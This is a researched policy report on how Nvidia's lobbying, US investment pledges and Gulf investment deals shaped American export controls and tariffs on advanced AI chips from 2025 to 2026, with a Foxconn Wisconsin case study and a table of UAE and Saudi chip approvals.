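Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, gave a speech that day calling for "strict and simple export controls" to stop China from catching up. On the H20, the speech matched what the government had already told Nvidia in private. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy*, contrasted it with the reported reprieve for the chip, and an industry analyst told her that the administration was "sending mixed signals".

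Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Data Center Dynamics dates the filing to 9 April, the date of the government's notice. The company expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock it might not be able to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading and that the controls also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

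The final charge was smaller, at $4.5 billion. Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s before its quarter ended on 27 April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. These losses were too large for the restriction to have been only for show.

Nvidia announced the pledge five days after learning that it had lost the argument over the H20. The company may have hoped to change the decision, but it also had another reason to please the president. Trump was threatening tariffs on imported semiconductors, and Goldman reported that Huang wanted a deal to soften them. In August Trump said that technology companies investing in the United States would be exempt from a tariff of roughly 100%. A promise to build in America could therefore help Nvidia even if it did nothing for exports.

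### Did the dinner delay the restriction?

The dates rule out the popular claim that the dinner kept the H20 on sale, but they don't show whether it had a brief effect or none.

The first argument that the dinner and the pledge had no effect is based on the government's schedule. Feng and Allyn's sources said that the controls were ready for the week of 7 April, and Nvidia received the notice on the Wednesday of that week. If officials did put the plan on hold, they delayed it by about two working days. At Nvidia's average rate of H20 sales that quarter, two days of sales were worth roughly $130 million. That is far more than the price of a seat at the dinner, but it is about 1% of the roughly $10.5 billion in sales that Nvidia expected to lose by the end of July.

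The evidence for a short pause comes from the two people who told NPR about one and from Mint's account of what happened next. Huang believed that he had made a persuasive case at the dinner, but Elon Musk, who was still close to Trump and had AI ambitions of his own, then told the president that any advanced chip in Chinese hands threatened American technological supremacy. According to Mint, Musk's argument and opposition from officials concerned with national security persuaded Trump to impose the restriction.

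Mint supports only part of NPR's story, because it does not say that the White House formally suspended the plan. Mint's account suggests that Trump was undecided for a few days, or leaned towards Huang, before others changed his mind. That would explain how well-placed sources could in good faith describe a reversal on the day the restriction took effect.

Private access may have influenced the decision even though Nvidia lost in April. If Mint's report is right, Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome and access to the president. He may have been right about the security risk, and the officials who agreed with him had no known stake in his companies. But the restriction, like the attempt to stop it, seems to have depended partly on who spoke to Trump last.

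### How Huang won in July

Huang kept lobbying after the restriction. Nvidia had already hired Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser from Trump's first term, who warned officials about the progress of Chinese AI developers and of the chipmaker Huawei. Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House, gave the same warning. In early May Huang met privately for about two hours with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Later that month the administration dropped the AI diffusion rule after Huang and other executives objected to it.

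Huang also gained an ally inside the White House, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who shared his fear that Chinese companies would take over the market. The two then won the support of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mint, Huang and his allies met Trump on 10 July in a meeting the White House had not announced. Huang argued that the restrictions helped Huawei and that Nvidia needed access to China's market and its AI researchers.

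Four days later, on the evening of 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had "assured" it that licences would be granted. Huang repeated the news in Beijing, where he was attending a trade conference. Kurtenbach (2025) noted in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* that Huang and other technology leaders had been pressing Trump to lift the restrictions. AMD said that the Commerce Department would review licences for its chips too.

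Nvidia still needed a licence after the July assurance, and in August it said that it had not shipped H20s to China for months. By then Trump had asked for a share of the revenue, and he and Huang had settled on 15%. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, puts the reversal after that agreement, but the assurance came several weeks before Trump raised the demand. Trump therefore added the revenue share as a condition after he had decided to allow the sales, so it cannot have been what persuaded him in July.

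### The reasons officials gave

Trump's explanation was that the H20 did not matter much. At a news conference on 11 August he called it "obsolete" and said China already had it in another form. But his administration had restricted the chip four months earlier, and nothing suggests that it became obsolete in between. In April Chris Miller, a semiconductor historian at Tufts University, had told NPR that the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, of China's own chips, and that China still could not make enough chips to meet its needs.

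Trump said that Huang had asked for looser restrictions, and described his own answer as "I'm giving you a release". This is better evidence of Huang's influence than anything NPR's sources said in April, because it is the president's public account of a company asking for an export decision and getting it.

Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason. They described the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Mint likewise reported that the decision was part of a wider easing of trade tensions, during which Beijing allowed a $35 billion deal between American chip-software makers to go ahead.

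That explanation appeared to conflict with testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. On 12 June, Gregory Meeks had asked him whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler said that BIS based its controls on "what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) and Meeks argued in a late July letter to Lutnick that the two secretaries had contradicted Kessler.

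The statements are compatible if officials imposed the restriction for security reasons and only later found it useful in the trade talks, but not if leverage was the purpose from the start. Either way, the security reasons still existed in July, and officials published no assessment explaining why they now mattered less.

Republicans objected as well. The Republican-chaired House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick on 18 July that Huawei and other Chinese makers could not produce chips at Nvidia's scale, so restrictions were unlikely to simply give them the market. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee called the reversal "abrupt and inexplicable".

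### Did April prepare the way for July?

According to Mint, Huang's argument about Chinese self-reliance and his half-trillion-dollar offer together "appeared to seal the deal" in July. White House spokesman Kush Desai linked Huang's access to his investments, telling Mint that Trump regularly talked to business leaders like Huang "who are making historic investments in American manufacturing". He also said that the only special interest guiding Trump's decisions was the best interest of the American people.

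Huang's personal relationship with Trump probably helped too. At an AI summit in late July, Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia because it dominated its market, but that this was before he got to know Huang. The two got to know each other at several meetings, including the dinner and at least one meeting at the White House in April.

It is hard to give the pledge much credit, because Huang had already made it in April and Trump restricted the H20 anyway. By July, Sacks and Lutnick had begun arguing Huang's case, Musk had fallen out with the president, and Washington wanted an easier relationship with Beijing. The pledge may have made Trump more willing to listen, but it was not enough by itself. AMD, which had no part in Nvidia's pledge, also benefited from the change of policy, although officials could hardly have let one company sell such chips to China while refusing its main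 American rival.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the groundwork theory. Huang used the months after the dinner to build on his access to Trump, and the reversal came within days of a private meeting where he asked for it. The pledge's effect is uncertain, because no one has said on the record that Trump traded the H20 for it.

Messages between the two men might have helped to settle the question. On 1 December 2026, Huang testified under oath to two House committees and named Trump and Lutnick as his main contacts in the administration. He could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either of them, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026). He said that he routinely deleted his messages, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

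## What is a pledge to build in the United States worth?

An investment pledge is a public promise to spend or produce a stated amount in the United States, usually without a binding contract. Officials can take credit for a pledge the day a company announces it, years before anyone can tell whether the company has delivered. Nvidia's pledge to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure did not prevent export restrictions on its H20 chip in April 2025, but chip companies have kept making pledges, and the sums have grown.

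### How a pledge could move a decision

Officials want jobs and good news to announce, and a pledge gives them both. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the White House called it "the Trump Effect in action" in *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) and dropped the words "up to", presenting the maximum as the total. In December 2026, after a week when Congress questioned Jensen Huang about smuggled chips, Trump flew to Phoenix to break ground on another factory for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* described his speech there as a chance to turn the conversation back to jobs.

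A pledge also gives the government a stake in the company's success. Officials who are counting on new factories in Texas have a reason to worry about anything that hurts the company building them, including export controls. When Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, he argued that Huang was essential to the health of the US economy. He may have believed this even without a pledge, since Nvidia is a very large company.

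Finally, a company can repeat a pledge, enlarge it or hold it back. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, met Trump in March 2025 with a plan to add $100 billion to the company's American spending, and added another $100 billion in July 2026. "Every time you meet with POTUS, you need to add $100 billion," Wei joked in Phoenix. In Texas, TSMC has reportedly told officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*.

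Nvidia repeated its own $500 billion figure at its conference in Washington on 1 December 2026, the day Huang testified to two House committees. It had probably planned the conference long before, so the timing proves little.

A contract makes it much harder than a pledge does for a company to change its plans. It sets out who owes what and by when, and it gives the other side a remedy, such as refusing to pay. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation and the goodwill of officials, but those officials have usually praised the pledge in public and may not want to point out that it failed.

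### Five questions to ask of a pledge

1. Who will spend the money? A company may be counting what its suppliers or customers will spend.
2. What will the money buy? The total may be the cost of new factories or the sale price of everything they make.
3. Over what period? Without an end date, nobody can say that the company has missed its target.
4. How much had the company already planned? Officials can fairly claim credit only for the rest.
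5. What happens if the company does not deliver?

TSMC's pledge shows that even the total can be hard to establish. The company had planned $65 billion of American spending before Wei's meeting with Trump in March 2025, and had received a $6.6 billion award from the Biden administration. Two later additions brought the total to $265 billion, with no timeline. In Phoenix, Wei spoke of announcing "another $100 billion", and Trump told the crowd several times that the total was $365 billion, correcting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had used the lower number. TSMC then confirmed to AP that it still planned to invest $265 billion. The White House used $365 billion again the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

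### What Nvidia promised

Nvidia worded its April 2025 announcement carefully. It planned to make AI infrastructure worth "up to half a trillion dollars" in the United States within four years. It would work with TSMC, which makes the chips, Amkor and SPIL, which package and test them, and Foxconn and Wistron, which build the finished systems. Nvidia had commissioned more than a million square feet of manufacturing space with these partners in Arizona and Texas. It expected mass production at the two Texas plants to ramp up in 12 to 15 months.

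The $500 billion is therefore the value of goods that customers would buy, mostly AI supercomputers, and not a sum that Nvidia promised to invest. Many reports confused the two. HotHardware's *Made In The USA* described Nvidia as "committed to spending $500 billion", and Goldman described the figure as investment in data centres. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025) described it correctly.

A factory can produce goods worth many times what it cost to build. Wistron spent $700 million on its Texas plant. If it assembled $20 billion of servers there over four years, Nvidia could count $20 billion towards its target, although the new capital would be only $700 million. Much of the value of those servers would come from parts made elsewhere. Nvidia did not say whether it would count the full price of a server or only the value that American factories added.

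Nvidia's pledge has a time limit, which TSMC's lacks. But Nvidia's partners own most of the factories, so most of the capital is theirs. Some of the production had also already begun, with Blackwell chips being made at TSMC's Phoenix plant on land TSMC bought in 2020. Nvidia named no penalty for falling short and no method for checking the total. Because it promised "up to" a certain amount, almost any level of production would be consistent with the pledge.

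### What Nvidia's partners had built by December 2026

Wistron officially opened its Fort Worth plant on 21 July 2026, about 15 months after the announcement and almost exactly on schedule. The plant was already mass-producing the board that carries Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Plant Services' *Wistron opens AI infrastructure manufacturing facility in Texas* reported that the plant covers about 324,000 square feet and that Wistron also plans to make Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, there.

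*Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026) described Wistron as the first of the companies that build Nvidia's systems to open a mass-production plant in the United States. This suggests that Foxconn's Houston plant, due on the same schedule, was behind. Nvidia had also promised in 2025 that its supercomputers would be made entirely in the United States, which requires packaging the chips there. Its chips were in production in Arizona, but its release of 1 December 2026 still described Amkor's packaging campus in the state in terms of the people it "could employ".

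The December release repeated the $500 billion as something Nvidia and its partners "plan to produce", but without the four-year limit. Meeting the pledge within four years would require them to average $125 billion a year. That is a little under half the annual rate at which the United States was importing computer processing units in the first half of 2026, when those imports totalled $143.2 billion, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). American demand is clearly large enough, but it is uncertain whether the factories can be ready in time, and the opening of one in July 2026 does not settle that.

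Nvidia's claims about jobs are looser than its claims about production. In its news summary, Nvidia says that it and its suppliers are "contributing to over 300,000 American manufacturing jobs". But that number, for which Nvidia cites a Stanford policy brief, is an estimate of the jobs that all data-centre investment in the country could support in 2026. Wistron's factory, the clearest product of the 2025 pledge, has created just over 500 jobs.

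### The trillions on the White House list

The White House keeps a web page that adds up pledges like Nvidia's. In November 2025, when the total was $9.6 trillion, Bloomberg Economics reviewed the 137 projects on the page. Bloomberg judged that $7 trillion could count as real investment pledges, while the other $2.6 trillion included agreements to buy goods such as natural gas or to expand trade, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Trump had said the total would reach $21 trillion, about three times Bloomberg's figure, as Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025) noted.

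Bloomberg's $7 trillion is the total that companies and countries promised, and the review did not establish how much of it they had spent. The total probably also counts some projects twice, because many of the pledges overlap. If a developer buys Nvidia servers for a data centre in Texas, the same machines can count towards both the developer's investment and Nvidia's production.

The total also does not show how much investment Trump's policies caused. According to the Cato Institute, about 83% of the companies' pledges, $2.9 trillion out of $3.5 trillion, were for AI and data centres. Companies were already racing to build these. PolitiFact had earlier examined one example, Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners presented at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Trump that they could not have done it without him.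 But Altman had been discussing a $100 billion plan ten months before Trump won the election, and construction of the project's Texas data centre had begun in summer 2024.

Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes Trump's tariffs, argues that companies trying to please a new president routinely repackage spending they have already committed to. It has reason to play down the tariffs' effects, but the Stargate dates support its point. CBS News also found that overall investment in the United States remained at typical levels.

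Pledges by foreign governments, which make up much of the rest, are even harder to value. Gregory Auclair and Adnan Mazarei of the Peterson Institute, a think tank that supports free trade, examined more than $5 trillion of these pledges and called them "clouded with uncertainty", according to the Daily Herald's *Top US trading partners pledged to invest $5 trillion in America*.

Goldman Sachs found that companies eventually made roughly four-fifths of the investment they announced during Trump's first term, according to The Deep Dive's *Economists Question Trump’s $10 Trillion Investment Claims*. But the Chinese company Alibaba dropped a plan to create a million American jobs, and Foxconn, now one of Nvidia's partners in Texas, cut a $10 billion factory project in Wisconsin to $672 million. Analysts doubt that today's much larger pledges will be carried out at the same rate.

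### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Foxconn's project is unusually easy to check because Wisconsin backed it with a contract. In 2017 the state set up tax credits for the company. Foxconn could receive the full $2.85 billion only after making its full investment and creating and maintaining 13,000 jobs, according to UW Extension's *FOXCONN What Does It Meand for My Community* (2018). In 2021 the two sides agreed to a much smaller deal, which they expanded in November 2025, as described in *Foxconn Announces $569M Investment in Wisconsin*.

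| | Jobs | Investment | Tax credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 2017 | 13,000 | $10 billion | up to $2.85 billion |
| 2021 contract, by end of 2025 | 1,454 | $672 million | up to $80 million |
| Results by end of 2024 | 1,242 | $717 million | $62.9 million earned |
| 2025 contract, by end of 2029 | 2,616 | $1.2 billion | up to $96 million |

The results come from the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state agency that awards the credits. By the end of 2024 Foxconn had created fewer than a tenth of the jobs and invested about 7% of the money in the original plan. It was doing well against the 2021 contract, because it had passed its investment target a year early and had one more year to create about 200 jobs.

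The contract did not make Foxconn build the factory it first described, but it limited what the state paid for a much smaller one. The credits Foxconn had earned by 2024 come to about $51,000 a job, compared with about $219,000 under the original plan. The contract also created records that a pledge does not. Foxconn needed at least 481 eligible jobs at the end of 2020 to get any credits for that year, and the agency counted 579, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation*. State law required auditors to review the agency's checks every year for five years, according to the Legislature's summary of the last review.

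Foxconn also had to pay the village of Mount Pleasant, where the site is, a $15 million "make-up fee" in 2025 for falling short, according to a headline in Urban Milwaukee. Nothing in Nvidia's announcement would let Texas or the federal government collect such a fee.

### Tariff relief and export licences

The government has openly offered chip companies lower tariffs if they build in the United States. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. His proclamation (Federal Register, 2026) also set out a plan for a second phase, for which the Commerce Secretary had recommended a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with an offset giving better terms to companies that invest in American chip production.

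Lutnick said in September 2026, "if you build here, you don't pay". He said that chip policy would follow the policy for medicines, which gave drug companies relief if they manufactured in the United States and agreed to the administration's pricing terms, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Trump told an audience in Phoenix that "when you make your product in America, your tariff rate is zero".

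These statements leave open what a company must do to qualify. Trump's version rewards goods made in the United States, while the proclamation would reward companies for investing, which they could do years before a factory produces anything. TSMC would benefit more from the proclamation's version. It expects to have only about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona even after it finishes its plants there, and much of that is years away, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Working On Semiconductor Tariff Framework*.

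So far, companies that pledge are mostly being offered relief from tariffs that the government has only threatened. It had still not announced the broader tariffs by 26 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. The relief companies get now depends on the product or its use, not on whether they have pledged anything. The January tariff exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research and start-ups, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. A review that could end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. When the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies in November, it again spared chips and servers, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new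 tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reported.

These exemptions weaken the incentive to build in the United States. A cloud company can import a server for a data centre in Virginia without paying the chip tariff, so a server built in Fort Worth has no tariff advantage.

Chip companies have no comparable public offer in export licensing, where BIS has published no rule that gives credit for American factories. The evidence that pledges affect licences is mainly timing, anonymous accounts and a few officials' remarks. Deals with Gulf governments, which want chips for their own data centres, come closer to an explicit exchange.

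The tariff offer makes the export evidence harder to interpret. If a company announces a factory shortly before winning a licence, the timing alone cannot show whether it wanted the licence or the tariff benefit, or whether it received the licence because of the pledge.

### Is this legitimate industrial policy?

Supporters can point to factories that exist. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, where it makes chips for Apple, AMD and others, and its expansion accounts for more than 12,000 construction jobs. Both parties want to reduce the United States' heavy dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. Biden pursued that goal with grants and Trump mainly with the threat of tariffs, which costs the Treasury less up front. Governments routinely bargain with companies over where they build, and this need not involve favouritism when the terms are public and open to every company, as Lutnick suggests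 they will be for tariffs.

The objections are stronger for export licences. A tariff offset would reward companies for building in the United States, which is what the tariff is meant to encourage. An AI factory in Texas does not affect whether the Chinese military would benefit from an H200. The best reply is that export revenue helps American companies pay for research and factories, and so strengthens the country over time. That is a reason to consider a company's exports as a whole, but not to favour a company for making a large announcement. Doing so would also favour companies that can promise hundreds of billions over smaller rivals that can't.

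Buyers can use exported chips within weeks, while a promised factory takes years to build and may never open. Wisconsin could withhold tax credits when Foxconn fell short of its pledge, but the federal government can't easily recover chips from a Chinese data centre. It could instead license exports in stages as a company meets its US investment targets. That would make pledges enforceable, but it would also mean openly trading national security decisions for investment.

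## Did Gulf states get AI chips in return for investment in the United States?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) largely did get chips in return for investment. In May 2025 it promised to match the AI data centres it was building at home with data centres in the United States, and US officials cited that promise when they eased chip exports to the country in July 2026. Saudi Arabia also promised investment and received chips, but neither government has published a term making one conditional on the other. Both countries had to satisfy security conditions, and their own companies waited six months after the agreements for the Trump administration's first approvals.

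### The end of the diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have ruled out an agreement on the scale the UAE wanted. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), likened the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy none, and dozens of countries in between, including the UAE, faced national caps. The basic cap was 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older relative of the H200, according to *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* (Tom's Hardware). A government could double its cap through an agreement with Washington, and a company that met strict security requirements could qualify for up to 320,000 chips. The rule did not require any buyer to invest in the United States.

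The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May, announcing Saudi investments, and in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, where the UAE signed its AI agreement.

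The Gulf pledges cannot fully explain the withdrawal of the rule, which also freed dozens of countries that had made no pledges. Chip companies and allied governments had objected to the rule too. The withdrawal left Washington in a strong position to bargain with the Gulf. Older rules still required a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the Commerce Department could now decide, without a published formula, how many chips each country received.

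### What the two countries promised

Saudi Arabia's package came to $600 billion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Much of it was Saudi purchases rather than investment, including an arms sale of nearly $142 billion and $4.8 billion of Boeing aircraft. The part most closely related to chips was a plan by the Saudi company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. The White House did not specify a number of chips for Saudi Arabia or mention any requirement to match data centres.

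During the same visit, Nvidia announced that it would supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years to Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The first delivery was to be 18,000 Blackwell chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The UAE had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Its AI agreement in May added a more specific commitment to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion.

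The centrepiece was a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts (GW), which the Emirati AI company G42 would build and American companies would help to operate. Under the accompanying pledge, if the first 1 GW opens there, Emirati investors should be backing at least 1 GW in the United States. The pledge is unusually concrete, because an outsider could in principle compare the two capacities. But the published wording does not set a deadline, or specify how much of an American project's cost the UAE must cover or whether projects that Emirati funds had already planned would count.

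The two governments have probably agreed to more than they have published. The published text of the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* covers the campus, includes a promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and sets up a joint working group. It contains no matching commitment, although BIS later described one as part of the framework.

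The US announcements also gave no number of chips for the UAE. Reuters and other outlets reported a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. According to Economy Middle East, Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. At 500,000 a year, reaching that number would take five years.

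The wider pledges are much harder to believe. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, so the UAE would have to invest four times that amount every year to reach the pledged $1.4 trillion in ten years. Saudi direct investment was only $9.5 billion. These figures leave out the shares and bonds that Gulf funds also hold, but the gap is still very large. In July 2026 BIS described Emirati direct investment in the United States as worth over $1 trillion, almost certainly because it counted the pledge as money already invested.

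### What the US government approved

| Date | Recipient | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle | Licences for Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies | AI chips without a licence |
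| July 2026 | G42 and the Emirati company Core42 | AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 |
| July 2026 | Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | AI chips in the UAE without a licence |
| July 2026 | MGX, an Emirati investment company | Favourable review of licence applications |

The October 2025 approvals are the clearest sign that investment affected timing. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Washington approved them after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount. But the approvals left out G42, so a promise of investment was evidently not enough to get the Emirati company a licence. G42's executives and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask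 for chips.

G42 and Humain received their export approvals on 19 November. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and did not mention investment. But Tom's Hardware reported that licences for Nvidia and its smaller competitor Cerebras to supply the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot check this. A dollar-for-dollar term would also differ from the one the White House announced, because the same money can buy different amounts of computing power in different places.

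G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, publicly accepted the principle of matching. "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US," he said in Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). G42 already had sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, which suggests some of the matching would have happened without a licence condition.

Saudi Arabia's investment pledge and its chip approval are linked mostly by timing. Humain received its approval in the week that Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) also listed an AI memorandum, a defence agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets and progress on nuclear energy. Because the talks covered so many issues, nobody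 outside them can tell how much the investment pledge contributed to the chip approval.

The chips were slow to arrive. They were reaching Saudi Arabia by February 2026, when Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch had arrived.

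The July 2026 rule was a much larger concession, because each earlier approval had covered a limited purchase. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the listed companies and government agencies buy AI chips without a licence or a cap on the number. The other end-use controls still apply. An Emirati company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an opinion, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role.

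When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not say how much the UAE had invested by then. The rule itself does not require investment, so a shortfall would not automatically end anyone's access.

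The US government can put pressure on G42 and Core42 because their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. They must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase the rule does not define, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The law firm expects the UAE arrangement to serve as a template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere.

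Saudi Arabia had not received the same status by late 2026. Humain agreed in October to take about 27,000 more chips from Nvidia, and The National noted that both Gulf countries still depended on US approvals. The Saudis had pledged far more than the Emiratis relative to their existing direct investment, so a larger pledge did not guarantee better terms. BIS gave military reasons for favouring the UAE, including its status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for the US military operation Epic Fury.

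### Did investment become a formal condition for other countries?

The Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have made it one, but withdrew the draft in March 2026. A document that Reuters saw set out terms that depended on the size of the order, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* and CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*:

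- Orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To avoid one, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to accept software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
- Companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the US government.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering investment in US data centres or security guarantees as a condition.

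Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives, while Tom's Hardware understood that the largest buyers would have to offer both. If Reuters was right, a country could get access by offering security guarantees instead of investment.

The Commerce Department confirmed on 5 March that officials were discussing whether to formalise the approach it had taken in its "historic Middle East agreements". Tom's Hardware calculated that a dollar-for-dollar investment requirement would double the price of the hardware for foreign buyers, but this overstates the burden because a buyer would own a share of an American data centre and could earn a return on it. A small country would still need far more capital than the chips cost, and its investors might have better uses for the money.

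The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for comment. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration over how to promote American AI abroad while protecting national security. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, described the draft as the administration's most substantive step towards a global chip export strategy since it scrapped the Biden rule.

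Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis. The November 2026 rule on remote access did not revive the idea of an investment condition, since Holland & Knight listed none among its changes. Matching investment therefore remains, for now, a term of only one country's agreement.

### Is it safe to send the chips to the Gulf?

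The main worry about the Gulf agreements is that China will obtain the chips or rent computing power from the data centres. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that some Trump administration officials raised the Gulf states' ties to Beijing and the danger that the equipment could help China's military. G42 had done business with Chinese companies for years. It cut those ties in November 2023 and promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment.

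Supporters of the sales argue that if the United States refuses, China will supply the region's AI systems. Fortune (2025) noted that Chinese infrastructure programmes already included significant AI and digital investments across the Middle East. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects Gulf data centres with American technology to help the United States outcompete Chinese AI in Africa and South Asia as well. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* includes such arguments, along with one from Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, a supplier to the Abu Dhabi campus.

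In 2025, Chinese chipmakers could not match Nvidia's scale, as the House China committee had argued in the debate over the H20. The argument about Chinese competition is stronger for the long term, because the Gulf states had money, land and cheap energy that they could have used to help Chinese suppliers grow.

G42 is piloting a monitoring system, which it calls a common operating picture, to address fears that chips will be diverted. The system uses cryptography to track every workload on the chips and shows US officials who is using them. If it works, it would help detect remote rental, which checks on a chip's location cannot. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system "incredibly positive" and said it was voluntary. Because G42 also runs the data centres, US officials would need their own way to confirm that the reports are complete.

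Matching investment does nothing to stop diversion, but it addresses a different security concern behind the diffusion rule, which aimed to keep much of the world's AI infrastructure in the United States. If every Emirati data centre has an American counterpart of at least equal size, the Gulf can expand without drawing computing power away from the United States. BIS made this argument in July 2026, when it wrote that the UAE would gain access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". There is therefore a stronger case for including the matching commitment in export policy than for including a company's promise to build a factory in Texas.

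Data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to war. On 10 October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300. Twelve days later Humain and Nvidia announced plans for a 50-megawatt installation in Saudi Arabia to serve one unnamed American customer, according to The National. American companies that rent computing power there would also be at risk from an attack.

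### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

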